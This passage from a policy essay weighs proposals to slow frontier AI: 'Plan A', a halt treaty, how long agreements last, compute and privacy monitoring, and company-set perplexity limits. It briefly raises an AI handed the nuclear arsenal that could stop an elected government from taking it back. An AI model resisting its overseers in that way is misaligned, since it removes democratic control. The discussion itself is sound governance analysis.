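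Lindblom's branch method can support either side. It favours small steps based on experience, as Krier does, but it also needs time to see the result of one step before taking the next. If AI changes slowly, Krier is right that the plan gives up a great deal of freedom for time people would have had anyway. If superintelligence is a few years away, his approach might allow only one or two attempts. Mowshowitz quotes the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who admits he has no idea which of these is the case.

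The answer about state power is weaker. An emergency power that a president rarely uses is less dangerous than a permanent monitoring system that officials operate every day. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help in a country with a free press and independent courts, but much less in China, where people have no safe way to vote out or publicly challenge a regulator.

### Who would settle disagreements?

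In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn argues that Plan A explains how each country could see and destroy the other's computers but not how the two countries would decide what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators consider this dangerous, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president and Xi shout, threaten each other and eventually agree to ban it.

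1a3orn thinks neither government would put its economy at its rival's mercy without better rules. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight. Nothing comparable would show that an AI project had become dangerous, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether an emergency had begun. A country that depended less on AI might start the destruction to gain an advantage.

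Kokotajlo replied in the comments that his team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better procedure. He believes published research and a mutual threat would be better than no agreement. But the Baruch Plan did specify how to punish violators, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. 1a3orn suspects Plan A omits a procedure for a similar reason, because any tie-breaking rule acceptable to one country would be unacceptable to the other.

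A modest rule might avoid that problem. If either country objected to a new training method, both could suspend it for 60 days while a joint panel published its evidence. After that, the method would stay banned unless both agreed to allow it. Each country could veto going faster, so neither could force the other to take a risk. But a country could object to harmless methods simply because its rival was better at them.

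China may also see less need for a deal than the authors assume. 1a3orn estimates that American models are about eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, robots and electricity production. Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout the deal. Mowshowitz cites a critic who thinks China might accept equality in AI but not permanent American superiority. The Soviet Union objected to Baruch's proposal for much the same reason.

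### How much could governments see?

Plan A would require nearly all advanced AI to run in data centres that governments could monitor, and it would ban new downloadable models. 1a3orn expects businesses, politicians and ordinary people to consult AI about almost everything, so a government with access to the data centres could read those conversations.

The plan protects some private use, but very little by 1a3orn's figures. It would allow the equivalent of 100,000 top-end 2023 chips to serve customers without keeping records, 100 million with partial privacy protection, and 100 billion with none. At those limits, about one-millionth of the computing capacity would be fully private.

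Alexander answers the surveillance objection in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by pointing out that the rules would apply mainly to chips costing around $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. This settles the worry about people's own devices but not about data centres, because people would still use their unregulated phones to talk to a monitored AI. Kokotajlo has said that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without the ban on downloadable models. Privacy would be better protected if the agreement itself guaranteed private use, because otherwise a government that wanted to read people's messages could stop allowing it without breaking the agreement.

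### Should development stop altogether?

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work. He expects that people who use AI to solve alignment will get wrong answers and proceed anyway. He would prefer a complete halt, which the scenario calls Plan S. Still, he thinks trying Plan A might produce enough alarming evidence to persuade leaders to stop.

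Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at his institute, have drafted a treaty for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and the Sanders bill. Governments would monitor any group of more than 16 advanced chips (16 cost about $640,000 at $40,000 each). The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier to hide.

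Plan A and the draft treaty differ on research as well as speed. Under Plan A, new methods would be published so that outsiders could check them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that someone would then find a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest equipment, and wanted legal limits on sharing such discoveries. Kokotajlo fears that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

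His main objection to a halt is that it wouldn't last. While honest countries paused, a secret project would slowly catch up, and people would have few new benefits from AI to make the agreement popular. He accepts that a halt might better prevent a few people from gaining too much power, and says he might support one if convinced that agreements could hold for decades. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a post that supports Plan A, argues that recent political momentum favours a halt, and finds it abhorrent to hand power to AI within little more than a decade.

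The handover is also the hardest part of Plan A to reconcile with democratic accountability. An AI that controlled the nuclear arsenal might stop a dictator, but it could also stop an elected government from taking the arsenal back. The plan's other steps are meant to be reversible, but the handover may not be. Governments could accept the ten-year delay without agreeing in advance to the handover.

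### How long would a deal have to last?

The choice between Plan A and a halt depends heavily on how long governments can keep an agreement. New START formally lasted 15 years, but Russia suspended it after 12. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years.

Suppose a deal has the same chance of collapsing every year. The table shows how likely it is to last ten years and how many complete years it lasts, on average, within that period.

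| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of lasting ten years | Average years gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 9.0 |
| 5% | 60% | 7.6 |
| 10% | 35% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 11% | 3.6 |

With a 10% risk of collapse each year, the deal would probably fail before its term ended, but it would still last almost six years on average. A legislature that took as long as New York's did to pass the RAISE Act could make three corrections in that time. Those years are a gain only if the collapse leaves the world no worse off than before the deal, which is why the plan to destroy the extra chips is so important.

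Software is a bigger problem because nobody can destroy an idea. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, a model that now needs 100,000 chips would need only two after ten years (3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000), and inspectors could never find every pair of chips. If the agreement slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the model would still need about 1,700. Tom Davidson has proposed limiting new data centres instead and letting software improve. If the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would begin with fewer chips, but Kokotajlo replies that everyone would still have the better software. Kokotajlo also wants plenty of computing power in case the safest methods are inefficient.

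American politics would also have to stay fairly stable, because a deal signed in 2029 would face presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario lets a president act almost alone, when private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and the Senate has to approve treaties. These obstacles would slow the deal but could also help it survive. The Senate approved New START, which ran its full term. It never voted on the Iran deal as a treaty, and a new president could abandon that deal by himself. Two agreements prove little, especially as Russia and Iran are such different partners.

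Citizens would also need to keep enough power to use the time gained. Under Plan A, most Americans would lose their jobs in the 2030s and depend on a government payment. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this situation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Countries could reduce the danger by strengthening courts, privacy rights and independent oversight before most people lose their economic influence.

One decisive agreement could make later mistakes easier to correct if it settled only a few things, as Norway's Panic Act did. An AI agreement could establish where the chips are, how each side can check and how to stop a dangerous project, and legislatures could still decide most questions about how people use AI. Krier's objection would become stronger as the agreement settled more of the next decade's questions in advance.

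### Limits that start with the companies

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. This resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, but companies would start it themselves. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

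Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

> perplexity = exp(-average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one-half, perplexity falls to 2. Anyone with access to a model can calculate perplexity with little computation, and unlike an ordinary test, it doesn't run out of difficult questions.

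Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long projects without improving its predictions of text.

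Kaplan's objection is serious because a limit on the wrong measurement could encourage the development it was meant to slow. A combination of measures, including independent tests of what AI can do and records of the computing power used, would be harder to cheat. The companies would also need governments, since a voluntary agreement can't bind a company that refuses to join.

Buterin has suggested another way to get people with different forecasts to agree. Governments could choose warning signs now, such as unemployment above 25% or a major disaster, and consider a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored earlier warning signs. Unemployment could also rise too late to serve as a warning if AI companies automate their own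 research before they automate most other jobs.

The broadest proposal sets a deadline but leaves nearly everything else open. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN's atomic commission, created in January 1946, also took about a year to reach its vote on the Baruch Plan. Ten countries voted for the plan but the Soviet Union did not, and an AI framework that lacked the United States or China would have the same problem.
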